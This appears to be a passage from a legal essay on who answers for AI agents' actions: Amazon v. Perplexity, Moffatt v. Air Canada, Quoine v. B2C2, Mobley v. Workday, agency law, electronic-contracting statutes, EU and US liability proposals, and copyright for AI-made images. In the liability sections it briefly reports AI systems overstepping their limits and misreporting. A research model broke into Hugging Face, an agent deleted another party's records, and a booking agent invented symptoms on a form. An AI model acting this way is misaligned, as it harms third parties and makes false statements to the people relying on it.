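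Amazon made its best argument about choice when it asked the court to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the petition's example of a user who types only "order paper towels". Perplexity's "reasoning layer" sends the Assistant into Amazon's store, where it presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through secured pages. Amazon concluded that the user never chose to visit the store and so did not access it, and that Perplexity made all the decisions.

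The conclusion doesn't follow from the example, because people do many things they haven't chosen under that description, as Davidson's naval officer did when he sank the *Bismarck*. But a short request often doesn't specify the shop, so the example does show that the user may not have accessed Amazon *intentionally*, which the statute also requires. A user who would have been just as happy with towels from Walmart intended to buy towels, and may have learned from the receipt that Amazon sold them.

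That could mean nobody meets the statute's conditions. The user accessed Amazon, but perhaps not on purpose, and on the judges' reasoning Perplexity didn't access it, even though its servers chose the shop. This isn't a serious defect in a criminal statute, because the rule of lenity allows some unwelcome conduct to fall outside the law. But "the user accesses Amazon" shouldn't be read as "the user is to blame for what happened there".

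The judges' treatment of the California law is less convincing. As SCC Online quotes it, that law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it "to be accessed". Even if the user does the accessing, a company whose servers issue each navigation instruction seems to play some part in causing it. The judges replied that the question was still which person accesses the computer or causes the access, and gave the same answer as on the federal claim. They may have been right to let the two claims "rise and fall together", as they put it, but their reasoning on the federal claim doesn't settle whether the company caused the access.

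*Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026) reports that Amazon also made a procedural argument, that the judges hadn't deferred to the district court's findings of fact. This argument would have been stronger if the facts had been in dispute, but the judges thought both companies described the system in much the same way, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The companies disagreed about what to call it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon pointed out that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons.

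The court refused to rehear the case on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

### From hacking to contract

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, and that Amazon is now relying on contract law. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the system is connected, because the ruling depends on how that connection was described. But this would be an awkward argument for Amazon, since its own expert had accepted that Perplexity's servers sent no requests directly to Amazon.

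The appeals court had left room for a contract claim, saying in a footnote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. Such claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying public data wasn't unauthorised access, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

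But hiQ had broken an agreement that bound it directly. Perplexity says Amazon has acknowledged that its conditions bind only its users. If so, the customer who sent Comet to the store is easier to sue for breach of contract than the company that built it. Amazon could try to hold Perplexity liable for inducing customers to break their agreements, which is a form of tortious interference. Wilson Sonsini mentions tortious interference among the claims the court left open.

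Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, now that the court has said they are the ones accessing the site. They probably face little risk under the hacking statute. Under *Van Buren*, people exceed their authorised access by entering areas that are off limits to them, and a customer's own order history isn't. That reasoning doesn't protect users from a contract claim, because Amazon's conditions restrict software agents even in parts of the site the customer is free to visit. Goldman is concerned that ordinary people could break rules they have never read, but also recognises that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that website owners need some way to keep out hostile software.

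Amazon has begun telling customers about the rule while they shop. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and people who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Users who try again after seeing that message resemble Ruth after the clear warning about her booking agent. The software may do exactly what it did before, but they have a weaker excuse than users who have never heard of the rule.

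### What a company's system tells people

Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused him the reduction.

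In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another.

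The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly telling people something false that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. It asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and found that it hadn't. This test didn't require anyone at Air Canada to have chosen the chatbot's words, so the airline had to pay for the false promise even though no employee had specified or made it.

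In June 2026, a German court treated the AI-written summaries in Google's search results as Google's own statements. Ordinary search results mostly repeat what other websites have published, and companies usually have more legal protection when they pass on other people's words. A summary is new text and can contain claims that appear on none of the linked pages. If it were not treated as Google's statement, someone harmed by a false summary would have no author to complain to, because no person wrote it.

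These decisions are compatible with the ruling on Comet. Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's own website, and it gave a customer, Moffatt, false information about the airline's own fares. Nobody suggested that the chatbot's answer was Moffatt's own act because he had typed the question. Comet operates between its user and somebody else's shop, so the court has to decide which of two parties is using the tool. If Comet's Assistant told its user that Amazon would refund an opened pack of toilet paper, Perplexity might have to answer for the statement even though the user accessed Amazon. That claim would be harder to win than Moffatt's, since Perplexity isn't the seller and may owe its users less care about other shops' policies.

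### What a trading program knew

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and these are hard to apply when the party's software made the deal. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that no person had looked at until they were over.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off prices from other exchanges, and the list of orders on its own exchange shrank. B2C2's program was set to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each when it had too little market data. That was about 250 times the going rate. Meanwhile, Quoine's system was automatically selling off the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it accepted B2C2's offers on their behalf. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

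Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake. A seller who knows that the buyer is badly mistaken about a term of the deal can't hold the buyer to it, and any human trader would have known that a buyer paying 250 times the market price had made a mistake. But no human trader at B2C2 was watching, and the program making the trades only followed its rules, so it had no knowledge of the mistake.

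The majority asked instead whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software knew, at any time between writing it and the trades, that such an offer would be accepted only by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The defence failed because he had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin to protect his company when data ran short, and had not foreseen these trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

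The majority's rule worked fairly well because one person had written the fallback price into the program, and the program only followed its written rules. A language model's developers don't write such rules. If an AI agent offered somebody's ether for 10 bitcoin, there might be no line of code containing that price and nobody who had thought about it. A court that asked what the programmer knew would then nearly always find that nobody knew anything, which would favor whichever side profited from the mistake. Courts could look at the user's knowledge instead, but the user may have typed "sell some ether if the price is good" and been asleep when the agent made the offer.

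Mance's approach works better in that case because it doesn't require anyone to have been aware of the trade when it was made. Its drawback is that it judges people by what they would have noticed if they had been watching, even though they used the program to avoid having to watch.

### Software that turns down job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court applied the legal term "agent" to a company whose software makes choices. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected each time, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after applying. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

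US laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither, since it only supplied software and its customers did the hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California let the claim that Workday was the employers' agent proceed. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. If that is true, it makes no difference that software rather than a person rejects them. By the same reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheets isn't the agent of an employer who lists applicants in one, because the employer still decides whom to reject.

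The agent here would be Workday, a company that can sign contracts and be sued, not its software. Lin's decision gives such a company a reason to care what its product chooses, since Workday could be liable for choices it made for its customers.

In May 2025, Lin preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither this decision nor the one in July 2024 found that Workday had discriminated against anyone. In July 2024 she had to assume that Mobley's account was true, and in May 2025 she had to decide only whether the applicants' situations were similar enough for them to proceed together.

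Lin gives weight to who chooses, which the Ninth Circuit left aside. Workday's software matters because it decides which applicants go forward, whereas Perplexity's choice of shop didn't make Perplexity the one who accessed it. This difference comes largely from the statutes, since liability for unauthorised entry depends on who went in, while liability for discrimination depends on who took part in the decision. If an employer had Comet read job applications and discard some, a court could hold that the employer accessed the recruitment website and still have to decide whether Perplexity was the employer's agent in rejecting people.

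## Statutes and agency law on acts nobody instructed

Whether Workday was the employers' agent mattered because people have long had to answer for what their agents do, including steps they never asked for. No employer can list every act it wants from its staff, so lawyers worked out rules for unlisted acts well before people began delegating tasks like shopping to AI systems.

### How the law treats a human assistant

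Suppose the owner of a small office tells her assistant, Tom, to reorder toilet paper. The last order was for one pack. The usual brand is out of stock, so Tom buys one pack of another brand. In a second version, he misreads the quantity box and buys a hundred packs.

Tom's actual authority covers what the owner told him to do and anything necessary or incidental to it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, quotes this rule from section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. In its example, a man hires an agent to buy some first-edition gaming books. The agent may sign a purchase contract, but not one that requires the man to arbitrate his claims that the seller bullied him at school.

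Tom's authority depends on how he could reasonably understand the owner's words, given the circumstances he had notice of. If she is boycotting a manufacturer but has never mentioned it, he has authority to buy its paper. This standard is more lenient than the scoring in AM-Bench, which penalizes an AI agent for breaking rules its instructions left out.

Apparent authority protects outsiders, who can't know what the owner told Tom. It binds the owner if the shop reasonably believes Tom may place the order, and if that belief comes from something she did, such as naming him as the buyer on the office's account.

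Scope of employment concerns torts, such as careless injuries, not purchases. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits while doing assigned work, but not for one committed during an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve the employer at all. Suppose Tom leaves the delivery on a shared staircase and a visitor trips over it.

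| Rule | What it asks | One pack of another brand | A hundred packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Did Tom reasonably believe the owner wanted this? | Yes, unless he knew she insists on the usual brand | No |
| Apparent authority | Did the owner give the shop reason to believe Tom could order this? | Yes | Perhaps not, if the shop knows how small the office is |
| Scope of employment | Was Tom doing his job when the visitor tripped? | Yes | Yes, unless he ordered the extra packs to sell for himself |

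If the shop can hold the owner to the hundred packs, she can seek to recover her loss from Tom, because he had a duty to stay within his actual authority. If it can't, the shop may have a claim against Tom. In both cases there is a person to sue for the mistake, though he may not have the money.

### Why the rules don't transfer directly

If Comet places the order, nobody is in Tom's position, because Comet hasn't consented to act for the user or taken on any duties. An official comment in the *Restatement* concludes that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A textbook chapter by Kleinberger (2011) takes the same view, even of programs that act as intermediaries. Kolt points out that the comment limits its conclusion to programs "at present", and that it cites one article in support and none of the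 earlier work that took the opposite view.

Consent and duties matter more for some of the rules than for others. Under the *Restatement*, any person can act as an agent, and that person's legal capacity determines which duties and liabilities they take on. A twelve-year-old whose parents send her to the shop can therefore commit them to a purchase, even if a court would hold her to very few duties. So an agent can bind someone without being able to owe all the duties of a professional agent. This makes it easier to imagine extending the rules on authority to software, but it doesn't help anyone recover the price of 99 packs from Comet.

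Making AI systems legal persons wouldn't help much either. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

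### The case for borrowing from agency law

Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents cause, without arguing that they are legal agents. Its rules on interpretation are the most useful for unspecified steps. A human agent has to work out what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes has to go back and ask. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise compares implied authority with the computer scientist's problem of getting a system to do what its user wants when the stated objective is incomplete. Developers could test a product against the standard for human agents. A system that goes from one pack to a hundred without asking fails that test, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

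The objections are mainly about who would pay. A principal generally isn't bound by acts beyond the agent's authority, and is less liable the less control they have over the agent. Kolt quotes two legal scholars, Simon Chesterman and Matthew Oliver, who think this makes agency law unhelpful for the AI systems that are hardest to control. Oliver warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. When Tom exceeds his authority, the loss can move from the owner to him, but with Comet it would stay with the shop or whoever was hurt.

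Kolt accepts this objection and suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. He would also apply the rule that principals are liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. That rule suits software because it concerns what people did and doesn't require the software to have exceeded any authority.

He is less sure about two other rules. One limits a principal's liability for such carelessness to foreseeable harm, which may excuse principals too often when a system's behaviour is hard to predict. The other holds agents with special skills to a higher standard of care. Applied to AI, it could discourage the richest companies from building specialised products and leave that work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

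### Liability without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, discuss laws that require intent. If an AI program has no intentions, the people who use it might escape liability under these laws for what it does. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts treat a program as if it had meant to bring about whatever results could reasonably be foreseen from what it did, and that they hold the people who design and use such programs to standards of reasonable care. They also argue that using software in place of a human agent should not reduce a person's duty of care.

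On their view, someone whose AI agent makes a contract can't escape it by saying they didn't know what the agent was doing. That is harsh on the user who receives a hundred packs, but Tom's employer is also bound by the purchases he was authorised to make, even if it didn't know about them. For harm, Ayres and Balkin compare AI systems to badly designed products, and would base each company's duties on what it contributed to the chain. Warning users about a fault wouldn't excuse a company for careless design.

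They defend objective standards by arguing that subjective ones exist mainly to protect human liberty. American law makes it hard to punish speech, for example, because people who fear punishment may stop saying valuable things. Programs have no liberty to protect and don't withhold speech out of fear.

But the people who would pay or go to prison do have liberty to protect. If a law punishes only those who break into a computer on purpose, judging AI by reasonableness instead of purpose could make a careless user guilty of something that wouldn't be a crime if they had done it by accident themselves. This matters less when the penalty is compensation. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a more selective approach, listing factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

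### Whose order it is

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, provides a simpler way of dealing with automated purchases. It calls a program that can act without a person's review an "electronic agent", but the program does not have to consent, be loyal or have legal personality.

Under section 14, which Ayres and Balkin quote in Connecticut's version, these programs can form a contract with each other even if no person knew what they did or looked at the terms. Users therefore can't cancel the hundred packs merely because nobody read the order. A complaint that the order was a mistake is separate, and the section leaves it to ordinary contract law.

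The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent that attribution.

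In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests looking for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user installed Comet, asked for the paper and will receive it, while Perplexity has more control over how Comet works. The user probably has the strongest link, but the Model Law leaves the user free to make a claim against the company that supplied the system.

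The guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will", but Article 7 would work just as well if they had one. The rule also doesn't require users to know about the system's individual operations, and the guide distinguishes attribution from liability. So such a statute can legally attribute the purchase to the user, but it isn't evidence about who acted in the philosophical sense.

Article 8 is optional and deals with surprises. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions hold:

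1. The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the person didn't expect it.

Suppose the user has bought one pack every two months for three years, and Comet orders a hundred. The user probably couldn't have expected this, unless reviews or Perplexity's documentation had warned that Comet misreads quantities. The shop has the order history, and anyone who looked at it would suspect a mistake. A court might therefore release the user from the order and leave the shop to pay for delivery. If Comet had ordered two packs, the second condition would fail, because many people buy two.

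Article 8 is closer to Mance's dissent in the Singapore case about the trading program than to the majority. The majority asked what the programmer knew, whereas Article 8 also covers what a party should have known. Article 8 doesn't help users who type "100" by mistake, because the drafters left people's own input errors to another treaty.

UNCITRAL made the article optional because many of those involved thought existing contract law could already deal with such cases. Consumers may need more protection than businesses. The European Law Institute adopted separate model rules on digital assistants for consumers in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

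### Harm and the defence that the AI did it

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), it bars defendants in lawsuits over harm from using as a defence the claim that an AI system they built, altered or used was to blame. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own words would conflict with this rule.

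AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new liability. A company can still argue that its product didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else shares the fault. If the man with the abscess sued the developer of Ruth's booking agent in California, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had made up the severe pain on its own, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent thoroughly and had no reason to expect a false claim like that.

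*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers shouldn't escape negligence claims just because the exact way an AI agent caused harm was new or obscure. The argument is persuasive when the general kind of harm was predictable, as with false statements on booking forms. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks the harder question of whether negligence is the right test at all if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to outsiders. Under negligence law, an injured outsider gets nothing if everyone was careful.

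The EU's revised Product Liability Directive avoids that result for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which might include the company that trained the model. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. But manufacturers generally have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect, so the victim may still bear the loss from an unforeseeable fault.

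The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The man with the abscess might have a claim if he could show that the agent was defective and that the false booking made his illness worse. PocketOS would have no claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and the data were professional. The user with a hundred packs would have no claim either, because an unwanted purchase involves no injury, property damage or data loss.

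Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. It applies only to products that reach the market after that date, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. If a country misses the deadline, its residents are worse off, because a directive binds governments and people generally can't rely on it directly against a private company.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing. The product rules fit those incidents poorly. For example, OpenAI had not yet put its research model on the market when the model broke into Hugging Face.

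### The American debate in late 2026

The Trump administration has argued that lawsuits will keep AI companies careful. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability laws work better than new rules.

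Lawsuits deter companies only if plaintiffs can win them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He may be overstating the problem for civil claims, which often require only carelessness, but the anti-hacking statute's intent requirement illustrates his concern.

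The administration has gone beyond lawsuits. In October its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it has since given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Members of Congress disagree about how much a victim should have to prove. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims over defective design and missing warnings.

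Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is stricter and would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face and the deletion of a neighbour's order records by an AI system in the mock-jury study. It doesn't seem to fit the hundred packs, because the money lost there is the user's, not a third party's.

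The rule's scope would depend largely on whose intention the final wording refers to. If a user tells a model to attack a rival's website, the user intended the attack but the developer didn't. Holding the developer liable would give it a strong reason to prevent misuse, but would also make it an insurer of its customers' crimes. If "unintended" means that neither the developer nor the user wanted the result, the rule would apply mainly to steps nobody specified.

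None of these proposals was law in early December. They could also affect state laws such as AB 316. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a September Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act draft would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Who would pay

The table compares a user's loss with a stranger's. The model bill in the last row comes from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group.

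| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | A hundred packs the user didn't want | Harm to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 | Law in nearly every US state | User, unless the law on mistakes helps | Not covered |
| UNCITRAL Model Law, Articles 7 and 8 | For countries to enact; Article 8 optional | User, or the shop if it should have noticed | Not covered |
| AB 316 | Law in California | Doesn't decide who pays | Whoever is liable under other law, with no defence that the AI did it |
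| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December | Not covered | Developer, for injury and some damage from a defect |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Proposed | Not covered | Developer, if it failed to limit hacking skills reasonably |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Probably not covered | Developer, even if careful |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably not covered | Developer, for unintended actions |
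| Future of Life Institute's bill | Model for legislators | Probably not covered | Developer, without proof of fault |

The contract rules put the cost on the user because a shop has to be able to trust the orders it receives. The newer rules on harm mostly put it on the developer. This fits Kolt's test because the developer can add a check on every order or form at little cost per customer, and usually has more money than the person who was hurt.

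PYMNTS cites a law firm's warning that a deployer's contract with its AI supplier doesn't bind consumers or regulators, so the deployer may have to pay a victim first and then try to recover the money from the supplier. The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt deployers and users from its new liability and void contracts that made them cover a developer's losses. It would leave negligence law in place, so the man with the abscess could still sue Ruth in the version where she knew that her agent invented symptoms.

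The rules on harm do little for the user with the hundred packs. Unless Article 8 or the law on mistakes applies, the best remedy may be an ordinary right of return. In the EU, for example, consumers can usually send unopened goods back within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage.

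## Authorship and credit for what a prompt left open

When an AI system produces something good, people want to keep it, unlike the user who wants to get rid of the hundred packs of toilet paper nobody asked for. Who the good work belongs to is a question of authorship law.

For *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), U.S. Copyright Office staff asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt listed more than a dozen other requirements, mostly about lighting and camera work. Gemini included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but left out the detailed wood that the prompt had asked for. It also filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression and added a human hand holding the newspaper, none of which the prompt had specified.

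Copyright depends on who made the choices a prompt left open, because it protects how someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat smoking a pipe, but they may not copy someone else's painting of one. American law requires very little creativity, but the author must be human, and hard work alone doesn't qualify a work for copyright.

### A machine named as the author

In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself just as the copyright owner. The Copyright Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did a federal appeals court in 2025. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports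 that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. That ended the case, but it doesn't mean that the Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts.

The rulings have little bearing on people who use AI in the ordinary way. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture autonomously, and the district court accepted this. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reports that he again said he neither prompted the system nor edited the image. So the courts didn't have to decide whether someone who writes a detailed prompt is an author. They also didn't decide whether the machine acted in the philosopher's sense, and neither did the judges who ruled that Comet's user is the one who accesses Amazon.

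### Why the Office thinks prompts are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office compares people who write prompts to people who commission a work. In one case it relies on, a charity had the idea for a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions and directions. An appeals court held that these were only ideas and didn't make the charity an author. In another, a man who had a printer rescale and reletter a collection of maps was the author because he directed the work in such detail that the printer only had to transcribe it. The Office thinks Gemini is much more like the sculptor than the printer.

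The Copyright Office's main evidence is an image of a cat that an AI system generated from a prompt. The system "filled in the gaps" in the prompt and ignored some of its instructions. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat. Some systems also rewrite a prompt before acting on it.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Midjourney, a popular image generator, lets users fix the number that starts the process and get nearly the same picture every time. Fixing that number wouldn't give anyone control over the hand, and a painter who could never repeat a brushstroke is still the author of the painting. The Office itself accepts that what matters is how much people control the result, not how well they can predict it, so its case depends on the gaps.

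The Office limited its conclusion to the technology generally available at the time, and a stray hand in an image from early 2025 is a poor guide to what image generators do now. A system that followed every instruction would have included the wood, but it would still have had to pick a breed if the prompt didn't mention one. Better technology helps systems follow what people specify, but people would still have to specify a great deal more before the system was only transcribing. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a detailed enough prompt should make its writer the author. The Office agrees that this could happen in theory, so the professors and the Office disagree mainly about how much detail is enough and whether present systems respond to it closely enough.

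### Chance in painting and photography

Artists leave things open too. The Office cited a submission by the artist Boucher (2025) about Jackson Pollock, who dripped and flung paint without deciding where every drop would land. The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers, the texture and where to add more, and that he carried out these choices with his own body. A wildlife photographer with a fixed camera chooses the place, the angle and the exposure, though not when a fox walks past.

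In the National Law Review, a commentator objects that many artists make small accidents part of their work. An American case from 1951, about engravings, gives this view some support. The court speculated that a clap of thunder might make an engraver's hand slip, and said that the engraver could adopt the result as his own. By the same reasoning, a user who likes the hand the AI put on the newspaper could adopt it.

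The difference is that the engraver had made the rest of the engraving. Daniel Gervais, another law professor, gave the Office the example of a man who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery. Even if it is exactly what he had in mind, choosing it doesn't make him the painter. This is a good argument against treating selection alone as authorship, but it is weaker against a user whose prompt helped create the picture, because the painting in the gallery already existed when the man arrived.

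Anscombe's point about practical knowledge doesn't distinguish the cases either. The user finds out about the hand by looking, but Pollock also had to look to see where the paint had gone.

### What a user can claim

People who use AI can still own a good deal of what they make. The table follows the Office's reasoning and examples.

| What the user does | What the user can claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
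| Writes a prompt, once or many times | Nothing in the picture, though a creative prompt may itself be protected | The cat |
| Gives the system their own drawing | Whatever remains visible of the drawing | *Rose Enigma*, a drawn mask with roses that an AI system made lifelike |
| Combines AI pictures with their own text | The text, and the selection and arrangement of the whole | The comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* |
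| Edits an AI picture by hand | The changes, if they are creative enough | Retouching |
| Marks part of a picture and has the system redo it | It depends on the case | A stream in place of a meadow trail |
| Uses AI effects in a film | The film as a whole, but not the effects alone | Background artwork |

In the second row, the user's own work has to be visible in the output. The Office refused to register a photograph that an AI system had redone in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the original was no longer clearly visible in the result.

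The fifth row is the hardest to defend. *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a post on law professor Edward Lee's blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that selecting and editing can't be separated from repeated prompting. Someone who circles the trail and types "meadow stream" may get a claim to where the stream goes, while someone who types "replace the trail on the left with a stream" has made the same choice in words and apparently gets nothing. The Office could reply that circling an area controls the placement more exactly. That is often true, but it makes the law depend on software details that have little to do with creativity.

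### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case tests what happens when a user tries very hard. He made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, then altered it with Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The picture won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. According to the Copyright Office, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith (2025), his work included entering revisions and prompts "at least 624 times".

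Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that his edits added something creative but asked him to exclude the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. When he declined, it refused registration. He sued in September 2024, and in August 2025 he compared his use of AI to the use of a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Office's lawyers reply in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Office would probably have registered the work if he had limited his claim, as it has for thousands of other works made with AI.

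The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (7 July 2026) still describes the case as undecided. The judge has to interpret the word "author" for himself, but the Office argues that he should defer to its factual findings, such as how far prompts control Midjourney, if substantial evidence supports them. He could uphold the refusal on that basis without deciding whether he would have made the same findings.

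The fact that Allen entered 624 prompts is weak evidence for either side. If he had entered the same sentence each time and kept the best picture, he would have been spinning what the Authors Guild, in its comments to the Office, called a roulette wheel. If he changed the wording each time in response to the last picture, he was influencing the result, and the Office is too quick to describe every revised prompt as another roll of the dice. But influencing a picture doesn't make someone its author. When a witness tells a police artist forty times to lengthen the nose or lower the eyebrows, the witness has a large effect on the finished face, but the artist is the one who draws it.

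### The Beijing Internet Court

A Chinese court gave the user's choices more weight. In the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu had used the picture without permission. The court held that copyright protects the picture and that Li has the right of authorship (Wang and Zhang, 2024, *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time*). The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70, in damages.

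The court started from the same premise as the Americans, that an author has to be human. In 2019 it had refused to protect automatically generated reports because they didn't express any person's thoughts, according to Akin Gump's *Court Recognizes Copyright in AI-Generated Work* (2023). Li's picture was different because he had chosen more than 150 prompts, set the software's parameters and kept adjusting both. The South China Morning Post quotes the court's finding that the picture reflected his "aesthetic choice and personalised judgment". (Li's prompts were mostly short descriptive phrases, so the number isn't comparable with Allen's 624.)

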